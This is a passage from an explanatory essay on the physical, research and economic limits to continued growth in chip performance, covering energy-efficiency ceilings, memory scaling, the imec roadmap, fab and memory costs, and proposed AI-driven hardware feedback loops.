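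The estimate for the number of transistors is based on a compact circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. The circuit needs 368 transistors, rounded down to 300 to allow for a better layout. In practice, only about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at any moment, so the best case is 30. The worst case of 3,000 assumes that control and reliability require ten times the 300 transistors, and that nearly all of them switch at once.

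The overhead is realistic. NVIDIA's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is still about ten times the 4,800 transistors a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

**Wires.** Charging and discharging a wire uses C × V² of energy per metre, where C is its capacitance per metre and V is the voltage. The capacitance of chip wiring has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre for at least 15 years. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals down, and better insulation could cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most. The best case nevertheless allows a tenfold improvement in capacitance. Ho and colleagues assumed that a wire is five times as long as the spacing between transistor gates, and that this spacing falls from today's 48 nanometres to between 38 and 2.5 nanometres.

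Multiplying out the ranges gives between 2.4 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule for the wires alone. (The paper's table has 1.3 × 10^18 at the top, but its text uses 10^19.)

An older flat transistor leaks about 10 nanoamperes. If the H100's 80 billion transistors each leaked that much, they would waste 520 watts. FinFETs leak about 50,000 times less, so the same number would waste about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues judged leakage negligible and left it out.

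They then drew random values from all the ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. A rough check, with every quantity at the geometric middle of its range, gives a similar 9 × 10^15. The random draws should give a lower average because the model adds the two energies, so a high value of either is enough to make the efficiency low.

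Ho and colleagues converted this ceiling to 16-bit arithmetic to compare it with the H100. A simple multiplier needs 16 times as many gates for numbers four times as long, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10^14. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

At the cited doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics processors (GPUs), reaching the device limit would take 21 years from 2023, until 2044. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 2038 to 2050. The Landauer limit is at most 20 doublings away, which would take up to 54 years at the same rate. The device limit would therefore stop the trend first, by up to about three decades.

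NVIDIA's Rubin performs up to 1.6 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule, counting the power of the whole system, so the ceiling is still about 300 times higher. This gap is larger than the H100's partly because the H100's figure covers the chip alone. Real chips also gain less from short numbers than the conversion assumes. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin about 9 to 12 times faster, while the conversion assumes 16 times.

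The supply voltage is the weakest part of the estimate. To switch at 0.1 volts, a transistor needs a very low threshold, and its leakage would be substantial. Ho and colleagues cite circuit studies that put the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts, and another analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5. At 0.5 volts, with every other input in the middle of its range, the ceiling falls from 9 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15. The trend would then reach the ceiling about 1.4 doublings, or four years, sooner.

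The ceiling also covers only the arithmetic. Fetching data from main memory takes far more energy, about 5 picojoules per bit in the figures Ho and colleagues list. A program that uses each number only a few times will therefore stay far below the ceiling, however good the arithmetic circuits become.

If the price of electricity stays the same, a limit on energy efficiency also limits price-performance. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so each dollar buys about 5 × 10^18 operations. If the hardware were free and ran at the energy-efficiency limit, a dollar of electricity would buy 10^22 operations, about 2,200 times as many. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, price-performance would reach this level in 19 years.

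### A ceiling on the speed of a flat chip

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* applies a similar approach to speed. The data cover 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and the model has four steps:

1. A regression relates a GPU's speed to its number of cores and its process size, meaning the nanometre figure in the name of its manufacturing process: log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size).
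2. Both inputs follow their past trends. The number of cores doubles every 2.7 years and process size halves every 4.8.
3. Process size stops falling at a minimum, which varies between runs of the model. Epoch AI chose a distribution with what it regarded as a hard boundary at 0.7 nanometres and most of its probability below 3.
4. The number of cores can still grow after that, but each core then gets fewer transistors. Growth ends when a core has as few as it can work with. The historical minimum was 600,000.

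The regression works well within its data. For NVIDIA's A100, which has 6,912 cores and is made on a 7-nanometre process, it predicts 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, close to the true figure of 1.95 × 10^13. In 1,000 runs of the whole model, the median date was about 2030 for transistors to stop shrinking and about 2033 for all growth to stop. Epoch AI predicted that a plateau would begin between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. This range excludes tensor cores, the specialised circuits that perform most AI computation.

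The newest chips have just entered that range. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card reached 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s in January 2025, and Rubin reaches about 1.3 × 10^14. Growth has already slowed. The RTX 5090 is only 27% faster than the RTX 4090 of 2022, which implies a doubling time of more than six years, compared with 2.7 years in the model's trend for top GPUs.

This slowdown happened because designers gave the extra transistors to the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers want, not because of physics. Rubin consists of two large pieces of silicon, each with about the same 32-bit speed as the H100 from 2022, although Rubin's 16-bit speed is four times higher. A plateau in ordinary 32-bit speed would therefore be weak evidence about when transistors stop improving.

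Process size is also a bad variable for setting a physical limit. Epoch AI concedes that it "seems to be a made-up term" but defends it as closely correlated with the smallest dimension of a transistor. That correlation held in the past, but the limit of 0.7 nanometres comes from the width of a fin in a laboratory transistor, and the industry has no reason to stop numbering its processes there. If process names were real lengths, going from 2 nanometres to 0.7 would fit eight times as many transistors into the same area, but the industry roadmap described below expects less than twice as many.

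The model also leaves out three-dimensional designs, which could raise the plateau by adding layers of transistors. It doesn't explicitly account for heat either, which could lower the plateau. I trust its rough date for when transistors on flat chips will stop shrinking, which other forecasts support, more than its maximum speed.

Combining the two models shows that a single flat chip would reach its limit on transistor count long before it reached the energy ceiling. In 32-bit arithmetic, that ceiling is about 7 × 10^13 operations per joule, so a one-kilowatt chip could perform about 7 × 10^16 per second. Epoch AI's plateau is 70 to 700 times lower.

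### Why memory cells have stopped shrinking

The fast memory on a processor, called SRAM, stores each bit in a cell of six transistors, four to hold the bit and two to connect it to the wiring. Markov noted in 2014 that memory cells were already shrinking more slowly. TSMC's densest cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process to 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process, then stayed at 0.021 in its main 3-nanometre process.

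Logic circuits kept shrinking partly because designers used fewer fins per transistor and fewer wires per cell. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so designers could not remove any more. The transistors in an SRAM cell also have to match closely, because each half of the circuit holds the other in its current state, but random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink.

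At 0.021 square micrometres per bit, a gigabyte of SRAM covers about 170 square millimetres, even without the wiring around the cells. Replacing Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory with SRAM would take about 60 of the largest chips that manufacturers can print. Large AI models therefore have to be stored in DRAM, which is much denser.

A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit as charge. The need to read the bit limits how far the cell can shrink. Ho and colleagues put the energy of a stored bit at about 10 femtojoules, which at one volt implies a capacitance of around 10 femtofarads and a charge of about 60,000 electrons. To read the cell, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire and measures how far the wire's voltage moves. If the wire starts at half a volt and has three times the cell's capacitance, a full cell changes the wire's voltage by 0.125 volts. Halving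 the cell's capacitance reduces that change to about 0.07 volts, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell about every 64 milliseconds. A FinFET that leaks at the rate Ho and colleagues give would drain 60,000 electrons in 50 milliseconds, before the refresh. So DRAM makers need special transistors that leak much less, and these are hard to shrink.

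A smaller cell must therefore hold nearly as much charge as a larger one. Manufacturers have managed this by making the capacitors taller and narrower, so that the capacitors are now tens of times as tall as they are wide. Each further cut in width requires more height, until the capacitors lean or their holes become too deep to etch.

### Stacking and bandwidth

Flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state disks, reached a similar limit in the early 2010s. Manufacturers stopped shrinking the cells and stacked them instead, going from 24 layers in 2013 to more than 300 by 2025. Bits per chip kept growing, and the price per bit kept falling because one etched hole forms a cell in every layer at once.

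The high-bandwidth memory beside an AI accelerator is also stacked, but each layer is a complete DRAM chip that the manufacturer has to make, thin and bond separately. A stack of 12 holds 12 times as many bits in the same area, but each bit is no cheaper. Stacking chips this way therefore extends a trend in capacity per square millimetre but does little to extend a trend in capacity per dollar. Several manufacturers are trying to build DRAM in layers as they do flash, which is harder because a DRAM cell has to hold much more charge than a flash cell.

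Geometry also limits bandwidth. Markov points out that connections can leave a chip only through its edge or surface, while the number of circuits inside grows with its area or volume. If a flat chip doubles in length and width, it has room for four times as many arithmetic circuits but only twice as many connections along its edge.

Energy also limits bandwidth. At 5 picojoules per bit, moving Rubin's 22 terabytes per second would take 880 watts. The 5-picojoule estimate is old and stacked memory uses less, but power still grows in proportion to bandwidth if the energy per bit stays the same. Engineers can therefore keep raising bandwidth for long only by moving data over shorter distances or in a more efficient form, such as light.

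### The industry's roadmap to 2038

The Belgian research centre imec works with most of the leading chip makers and publishes a widely used forecast of their technology. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038, CFET transistors become viable* gives the main dimensions. The generation names are in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 follows the 2-nanometre generation, N2. Gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble logic. Multiplying the two gives a common measure of how much space logic takes up.

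| Generation | Expected year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Logic density, calculated here from the two dimensions, grows 3.2-fold in 12 years, which is about 10% a year or one doubling every seven years. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give a 64-fold increase over the same period. The trend has slowed even if every generation arrives on time.

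The gate pitch barely changes after 2030, so nearly all the later gains come from reducing cell height. The leading way to do this is the CFET, or complementary field-effect transistor, which puts the n-type transistor of each CMOS pair on top of the p-type one instead of beside it. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious, 2026) reports that Intel's experiments shrank logic circuits by 30% to 50%, which would raise density by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Manufacturers can stack the pair only once, and imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs for adoption in the logic technology* lists extending the design to later generations as "an industry concern".

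The roadmap's dates are already slipping. According to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, imec's chief executive said in November that CFETs would not be commercial until 2036, three years later than imec had suggested in the middle of the year. The new date matches the A5 generation, so A7 would have to be built without them. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* described the 2022 version of the roadmap, which put the 2-nanometre generation in 2024 and ended with A2 in 2036. The current version puts A2 at around 2041.

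Chip makers have nonetheless built stacked transistors. TSMC has shown a CFET test circuit with about 1,000 transistors (TrendForce, *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038*, 2026). In June, IBM announced a stacked design called Nanostack, which it said opened the way to at least another decade of scaling (Chen, *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*, 2026). IBM expects production in five years at the earliest, and no company has announced a date for mass-producing CFETs.

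Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip, which is already on sale, uses a coarser approach that stacks whole blocks of logic instead of individual transistors. 快科技 reports that this raised the chip's density by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre.

imec expects the transistors that follow CFETs to have channels made of two-dimensional materials, which are sheets one molecule thick. A gate controls a thin channel better than a thick one, so a thin channel can be shorter without leaking. Silicon only a few atoms thick conducts badly because its rough surfaces scatter electrons, whereas some two-dimensional materials have naturally smooth surfaces.

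In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML announced that they had made both n-type and p-type transistors of this kind on standard 300-millimetre wafers, with a gate pitch of 50 nanometres. *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling* (James, 2026) reports a gate length of 28 nanometres and a yield of 94%. That yield is impressive for a research process, but a processor with 80 billion such transistors would have nearly five billion faulty ones, and the pitch is no finer than in today's silicon. An earlier eeNews Europe article, *imec adds 2d semiconductor channels to logic scaling roadmap*, listed the remaining problems as depositing the material, adding the impurities that tune it, finding a good p-type version, attaching the insulator, making low-resistance contacts and bringing the technology into commercial factories.

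For memory, imec plans to move much of the SRAM off the processor. Cache would go on separate layers and eventually on the interposer, the slab of silicon that connects a processor to its memory. alwaysbecurious reports a target of 300 megabits per square millimetre on the interposer by about 2041, up from 40 now, which means doubling every five years. The bandwidth target rises 200-fold between 2028 and 2041, doubling every 1.7 years, which is faster than the bandwidth of Google's chips has grown since 2017. Nobody has built these devices yet, so the targets are weak evidence for a forecast.

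### Heat as the limit on stacking

If layers can be added indefinitely, the gate pitch hardly matters. Flash memory has hundreds of layers, but it produces little heat because nearly all its cells are idle at any moment. Logic circuits are more active, and their heat has to leave through the outside of the stack, which limits how many layers they can have.

Suppose a chip has a cooled surface of area A, and the cooling system can remove q watts from each unit of area. If an operation releases E joules, then

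operations per second = q × A / E.

The formula gives the same limit for any number of layers. Once a flat chip gives off as much heat as the cooling system can remove, adding a second layer means running both at half the rate. With cooling of one watt per square millimetre and the efficiency ceiling of Ho and colleagues, one square centimetre of surface could support at most 4.7 × 10^17 four-bit operations per second.

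The lower layers also get hotter, because their heat has to pass through the upper ones. If all the layers give off the same heat and each boundary has the same thermal resistance, the temperature rise of the bottom layer is proportional to 1 + 2 + ... + n, or n(n + 1)/2, for n layers. The rise is 10 times as large with four layers as with one, and 55 times as large with ten. Tom's Hardware reports that imec expects stacked chips to need better cooling, better heat spreading and temperature sensors throughout the chip. Pumping coolant between the layers would help, but the channels take up space and lengthen the connections.

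Stacking still saves some energy because it shortens the wires between circuits. It can also speed up calculations that need constant communication. Markov bases this on a result that David Fisher published in 1988. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in t steps a flat machine can combine the work of at most about t² units. Each unit has worked for at most t steps, so the total is at most about t³ operations. A calculation with T operations therefore needs at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat machine and, by the same reasoning, T^(1/4) on a three-dimensional one. For a trillion operations, stacking lowers the minimum from about 10,000 steps to about 1,000.

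A tenfold gain is worth having, but it needs a stack about as deep as it is wide. Markov saw the main benefits of stacking only two or three layers as better manufacturing yield, more bandwidth, and the freedom to make memory and logic by different processes. Stacking will probably improve memory more than arithmetic, and memory is where AI accelerators most need improvement.

### Does a limit on one technology matter?

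Kurzweil's argument about successive technologies applies to all these calculations, because a limit on silicon transistors is not a limit on whatever replaces them. This is logically correct, and Ho and colleagues accept it explicitly. Their ceiling does not cover reversible circuits, light-based connections, analog computing, memory that performs arithmetic, or engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes.

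History also supports the reply, with the FinFET and stacked flash as examples. But a possible successor can continue a trend only once it exists, works at scale and is cheap enough to replace the earlier technology.

The **existence** of a replacement can be checked years ahead, because new chip technologies take a long time to get from the laboratory to the factory. Researchers were building FinFETs in the late 1990s, and Intel began selling chips with them in 2012. Printing with extreme ultraviolet light, which replaced 193-nanometre lasers for the finest patterns, took more than 30 years to go from the first experiments to mass production in 2019. If the energy ceiling starts to limit progress in the 2040s, a replacement that arrives in time should be working in a laboratory by about 2030.

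The two candidates nearest to production, CFETs and transistors made of two-dimensional materials, do not pass this test for energy. Both are still switches that move charge along wires, so most of the calculation by Ho and colleagues applies to them. They would extend the trend in density but leave the efficiency ceiling roughly where it is. Exceeding that ceiling would take a different kind of machine, such as one with reversible logic.

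**Working at scale** has been the harder requirement. Markov described reversible circuits that ran at 4 kelvin and dissipated less than the Landauer limit, but said they apparently did not scale to large sizes and were no more practical than ordinary superconducting circuits. A 2004 roadmap for quantum computing forecast 50 digital qubits, the quantum version of bits, by 2012. Markov attributed missed forecasts like this one to forecasters who counted on solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them. Even a successful quantum computer would not continue the general trend, because it would be faster only for certain problems, which do not include tasks such as sorting.

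A successor also has to overtake a technology that is still improving. Markov found in 2014 that silicon circuits were improving more slowly than before, but still faster than the most viable alternatives. Epoch AI adds that the industry has spent immense sums perfecting field-effect transistors, so a technology that is better in principle would still need years of investment to catch up.

The reply is therefore strong for the next ten to fifteen years, because the successor devices already exist, though they improve density more slowly than Moore's law did. It is much weaker for the 2040s and beyond, because continuing the trend in energy efficiency would depend on a technology that nobody has yet made practical.

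**Affordability** may limit a trend sooner than either of the other conditions. Markov observed that near-term obstacles are always tied to costs and capital. By 2014, the cost of designing an advanced chip had doubled within a few years, making the newest manufacturing processes too expensive for chips with small markets.

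## Counting the money, research and demand behind the trend

A curve of transistor counts over time leaves out how many people worked on the transistors and what the work cost, both of which also grew. Extending the curve therefore means assuming that companies will keep adding researchers, building more expensive factories and finding customers to pay for both.

### How much research a doubling takes

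*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper uses data from 1971 to 2014 and treats growth in density as a steady 35% a year, or a doubling every two years.

They calculated the number of "effective researchers" by dividing the main chip companies' research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A company that spends $1 billion on research in a year when such a worker earns $100,000 has 10,000 effective researchers. The OECD notes that this is not a headcount, since some of the money buys equipment and materials.

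Research productivity is then

research productivity = growth rate / effective researchers.

If the research effort of 1971 is one unit, each unit produced growth of 35% a year in 1971 and 1.9% a year in 2014, when the effort was 18 units. At the 2014 productivity, an industry with only the 1971 effort would have needed 36 years for a doubling.

A more realistic case is that effort stops growing but does not shrink.

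1. The 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain 21.5 doublings.
2. Effort grew 18-fold, or by a factor of 18^(1/21.5) = 1.144 per doubling. Each doubling was about 14% harder than the one before.
3. If effort stays constant from now on, each doubling takes 14% longer instead. The first takes 2 years, the second 2.3, the third 2.6 and the tenth 6.7.

| Years from now | Growth if effort keeps rising | Growth if effort stays constant | Doubling time by then, constant effort |
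|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32-fold | 16-fold | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 4.9 years |
| 30 | 33,000-fold | 380-fold | 6.3 years |

With constant effort, ten doublings take 39 years instead of 20.

If the same ratio also applies to speed and energy efficiency, it gives the research effort needed to reach a physical limit on schedule. The 20 doublings to the Landauer limit would take 15 times today's effort, which is conceivable. The 116 doublings to Lloyd's ultimate laptop would take about six million times today's effort. An industry with only 1,500 researchers today would need nine billion, more than the world's population.

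### Is the 18-fold figure sound?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on this choice. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so if each idea added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that the next doubling unsurprisingly took more people, because chips were already 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings.

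In a response that Guzey and colleagues print as an appendix, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit and say that their claim is about exponential growth. That answer is enough for a forecaster, who is extending a constant percentage growth rate. Guzey and colleagues accept that the unit is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain such a rate.

Their objections to the measure of effort matter more. Only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, so the company's research budget overstates its work on transistors. Bloom and colleagues had made a narrower estimate that leaves out other research, and it gives an 8-fold rise. Guzey and colleagues then make some further assumptions to see whether the result could disappear:

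- Semiconductor firms now work on twice as many applications, such as sensors and solar cells, which reduces the rise to 4-fold.
- The most gifted engineers left for software, which made the average researcher a quarter as productive and cancels the rest of the rise.
- The firms grew old and bureaucratic, which halved their output again, so the ideas themselves became twice as easy to find.

Bloom and colleagues call this a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. They doubt that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

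Dividing by wages counts lower-paid researchers for less. This is meant to correct for talent, but pay does not follow talent closely. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who later designed Apple's first computers. His salary at Hewlett-Packard in 1976 was only 1.22 times that of the average male graduate.

The adjustments for talent and bureaucracy, even if they were right, would not make the trend easier to sustain. A doubling would still take more effort, whether because the best engineers went to Google or because Intel became slow. Only the adjustments for unrelated research reduce the effort that a forecaster has to project. With an 8-fold rise, ten doublings at constant effort would take 32 years, and with a 4-fold rise they would take 27. Every version of the estimate therefore implies a slowdown, though its size is uncertain.

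### Factories, machines and the firms that can afford them

A leading chip factory cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more today. If a company spreads $20 billion over five years of production at 50,000 wafers a month, the factory adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer, before materials, wages or power. A rival that can sell only half as many wafers has to recover about $13,300 on each.

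Small producers therefore stop making leading-edge chips. More than twenty companies made them in the early 2000s. After GlobalFoundries stopped in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remained.

TSMC's spending shows how much a chipmaker must invest to stay competitive. The company plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a report on its October results. The midpoint is $15.5 billion a quarter, or a third of its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion. TSMC can afford this because its sales are growing fast. It forecasts 44% growth for the full year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

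The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Its newest model costs up to $400 million, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). The machine raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the diffraction formula shrinks the finest detail in a single exposure from about 20 nanometres to 12.

TSMC nevertheless held back because it judged that the gain in productivity did not justify the price, so for several years price has been the binding limit on printing finer patterns there. Samsung plans to use the machines for mass production from 2028 and TSMC from 2030, when TSMC's chief executive expects the cost to be acceptable. Ten of the machines are already running at four chip makers, and Huang (2026) concludes in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends less on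 the optics than on whether chip makers can justify the cost.

ASML's position also lets it charge more. In July, Shilov reported that the company wanted to raise the prices of its existing machines (*ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*, 2026). By October, ASML expected demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

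### The customers who pay for it

Most of this money ultimately comes from a few companies that build data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital investment of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
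| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Besides chips, these totals include buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown by about 71% a year. Five more years at that rate would bring it to more than $10 trillion in 2031, nearly a tenth of current annual world output. Growth in spending has to slow well before then, and growth in installed computing power will slow with it unless chips improve faster.

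Demand was still strong in late 2026. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and that Microsoft's finance chief said demand exceeded supply. But over the past year Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. A company with negative free cash flow depends on its savings and on lenders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in a day after its earnings and revenue missed expectations. If investors lose patience, they could slow the trend within a year or two, decades before it reaches its physical limits.

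### Memory prices as a test

Memory is now the largest cost in an AI accelerator. Epoch AI estimated what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their AI chips and found that memory's share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. That latest share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all the cost estimates were wrong in the directions that most lower or raise it. Processor silicon accounted for 13%. Epoch AI also reported that total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory made up about $20 billion of the increase.

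With those shares, halving the cost of the processor silicon would make an accelerator's components only 6.5% cheaper, while a 50% rise in the price of memory would make them 31.5% more expensive. A price-performance forecast that considers only transistors omits most of the component cost.

DRAM prices rose sharply in 2026. A standard 16-gigabit chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to contract prices in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price across all DRAM reached $1.90 per gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents before the shortage, and the newest high-bandwidth memory was heading towards $4. The industry's third-quarter revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) puts it at more than $192 billion.

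The price of the 16-gigabit chip rose by a factor of 5.5 in eleven months. The rise cancelled about ten years of progress at the pace of the 2010s, when DRAM prices fell tenfold every 14 years. It was more than four times the yearly volatility of 0.38 that Farmer and Lafond measured for DRAM, so their formula would have given it a probability close to zero.

### How price per bit can rise without a physical limit

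The price of memory depends on demand as well as production costs. New memory factories take years to build, so supply can hardly respond to a sudden rise in demand. Suppose supply is fixed and buyers purchase 0.2% less memory when the price rises by 1%. If demand increases by 40% at every price, the price has to rise by a factor of 1.4^(1/0.2), or about 5.4, before demand matches supply. That is close to the actual rise, though the 0.2 is an assumption.

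High-bandwidth memory makes the shortage worse because it uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. A manufacturer that moves 10% of its wafers to it makes about 7% fewer bits. Demand for ordinary DRAM also contributes to the shortage. TechRadar reports that ordinary DRAM revenue grew even faster in the third quarter, because AI agents need many conventional servers. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%, as their makers had to compete with data centres for memory.

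The difficulty of shrinking DRAM cells may have slowed the growth of supply, but it cannot explain a fivefold rise in price in less than a year. Samsung earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the quarter, whereas if engineers had reached a limit on DRAM, costs would have risen and squeezed manufacturers' profits. Manufacturers were also still shipping more bits and moving to more advanced processes, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026).

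The previous shortage also ended, and server memory fell far below the price of about $1 per gigabit it had reached in 2018. The current shortage may last longer. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) lists forecasts from the market research firm TrendForce, in which price increases get smaller through 2027. Compounded, these increases would leave ordinary DRAM 19% to 51% more expensive at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026.

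While the shortage lasts, it absorbs money that would otherwise buy more computing power. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it, including flash, will grow from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 goes to processors, buildings, power and everything else besides memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, but only $48 of it on those other things, 9% less than the year before.

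A forecaster should separately record bits per square millimetre, manufacturing cost per bit and price per bit. A line fitted to the last two years of prices would give a meaningless growth rate.

### Could AI supply the missing research?

Bloom and colleagues' finding is discouraging only if researchers must be human. Computers already help design chips and run the factories that make them, and Guzey and colleagues ask how anyone could account for this self-reinforcing effect of Moore's law. AI could make the effect much stronger.

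Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describe feedback loops in software and in hardware. The two hardware loops work as follows:

- **Chip technology.** AI takes over the mental work of research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. The resulting chips are better, so developers can run more and better AI, which does more research on chips.
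- **Chip production.** Robots build and run chip factories, including the mining and transport that supply them. The factories make more chips, which run AI systems that design better robots, which build more factories.

They expect AI to automate chip technology before chip production, because production also requires advanced robotics. Both loops have delays. Manufacturers need many months to bring a new technology into their factories and print a large stock of chips, and a new factory takes years to build.

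Davidson and colleagues say a feedback loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. They cite historical data showing that each doubling of hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Bloom and colleagues' figures for transistors imply almost the same ratio, with effort rising 18-fold (4.2 doublings) while the transistor count doubled 21.5 times. Bloom's team used such figures to show that human effort has to keep growing. Forethought argues that the same figures imply that growth would accelerate if the chips supplied the effort.

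Suppose AI did all the research, and the amount of research rose in proportion to the computing power of the chips. Each doubling would provide twice as much research effort for the next one, which would be only 14% harder, so the next one would take 1.144/2, or 57%, as long. If the first doubling took 2 years, the second would take 1.1 years and the third 8 months, and infinitely many would fit into less than five years. That is impossible, so delays and physical limits would have to end the acceleration at some point.

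The main uncertainty is how far thinking can replace laboratory work. Chip research also needs test wafers, measuring equipment and time on production machines, which more AI does not directly provide. In this simple model, the loop accelerates as long as doubling the amount of thinking raises overall research effort by more than 14%. The increase might not be that large if engineers already have more good ideas than they can test. Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 65% that the chip-technology loop accelerates by itself, and about 80% for the chip-production loop. These estimates are judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

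### How much room the loops would have

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far each loop could raise computing power.

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology, present kind of chip | About 2 | Roughly 200-fold room in energy efficiency |
| Chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | About 6 in total | 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, against 10^13 today |
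| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power raises energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production using all the Sun's energy | About 9 more | Solar power collected in space |

The second estimate is generous because it assumes that an 8-bit operation erases only about ten bits, each using the minimum energy. The margin that Ho and colleagues allowed for reliable switching would lower the estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, though reversible computing could recover some of that.

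Chip production on Earth could grow about 300,000-fold, or 18 doublings. If production doubled every two years, this would take 36 years. Most of this growth would require covering much of the planet with solar panels, so people would have to agree to it long before physics became an obstacle.

Forethought presents the estimates as a rough research note that sets human constraints aside. It warns that "progress could slow long before effective physical limits are reached", because of diminishing returns, regulation or other factors. The table therefore supports premise 3, that the limits are far away, but premise 4, that nothing else intervenes, remains an assumption.

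### Evidence that the loops are working

A chip-technology loop would reverse the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found, so growth in a physical measure, such as operations per joule, would rise relative to the number of human researchers. Analysts would have to separate what companies spend on people from what they spend on running AI, since total research spending counts both as effort. Widespread use of AI in chip design would not be enough to show such a loop, because the work may just move to the next bottleneck, and it would not show how far AI systems direct the research themselves.

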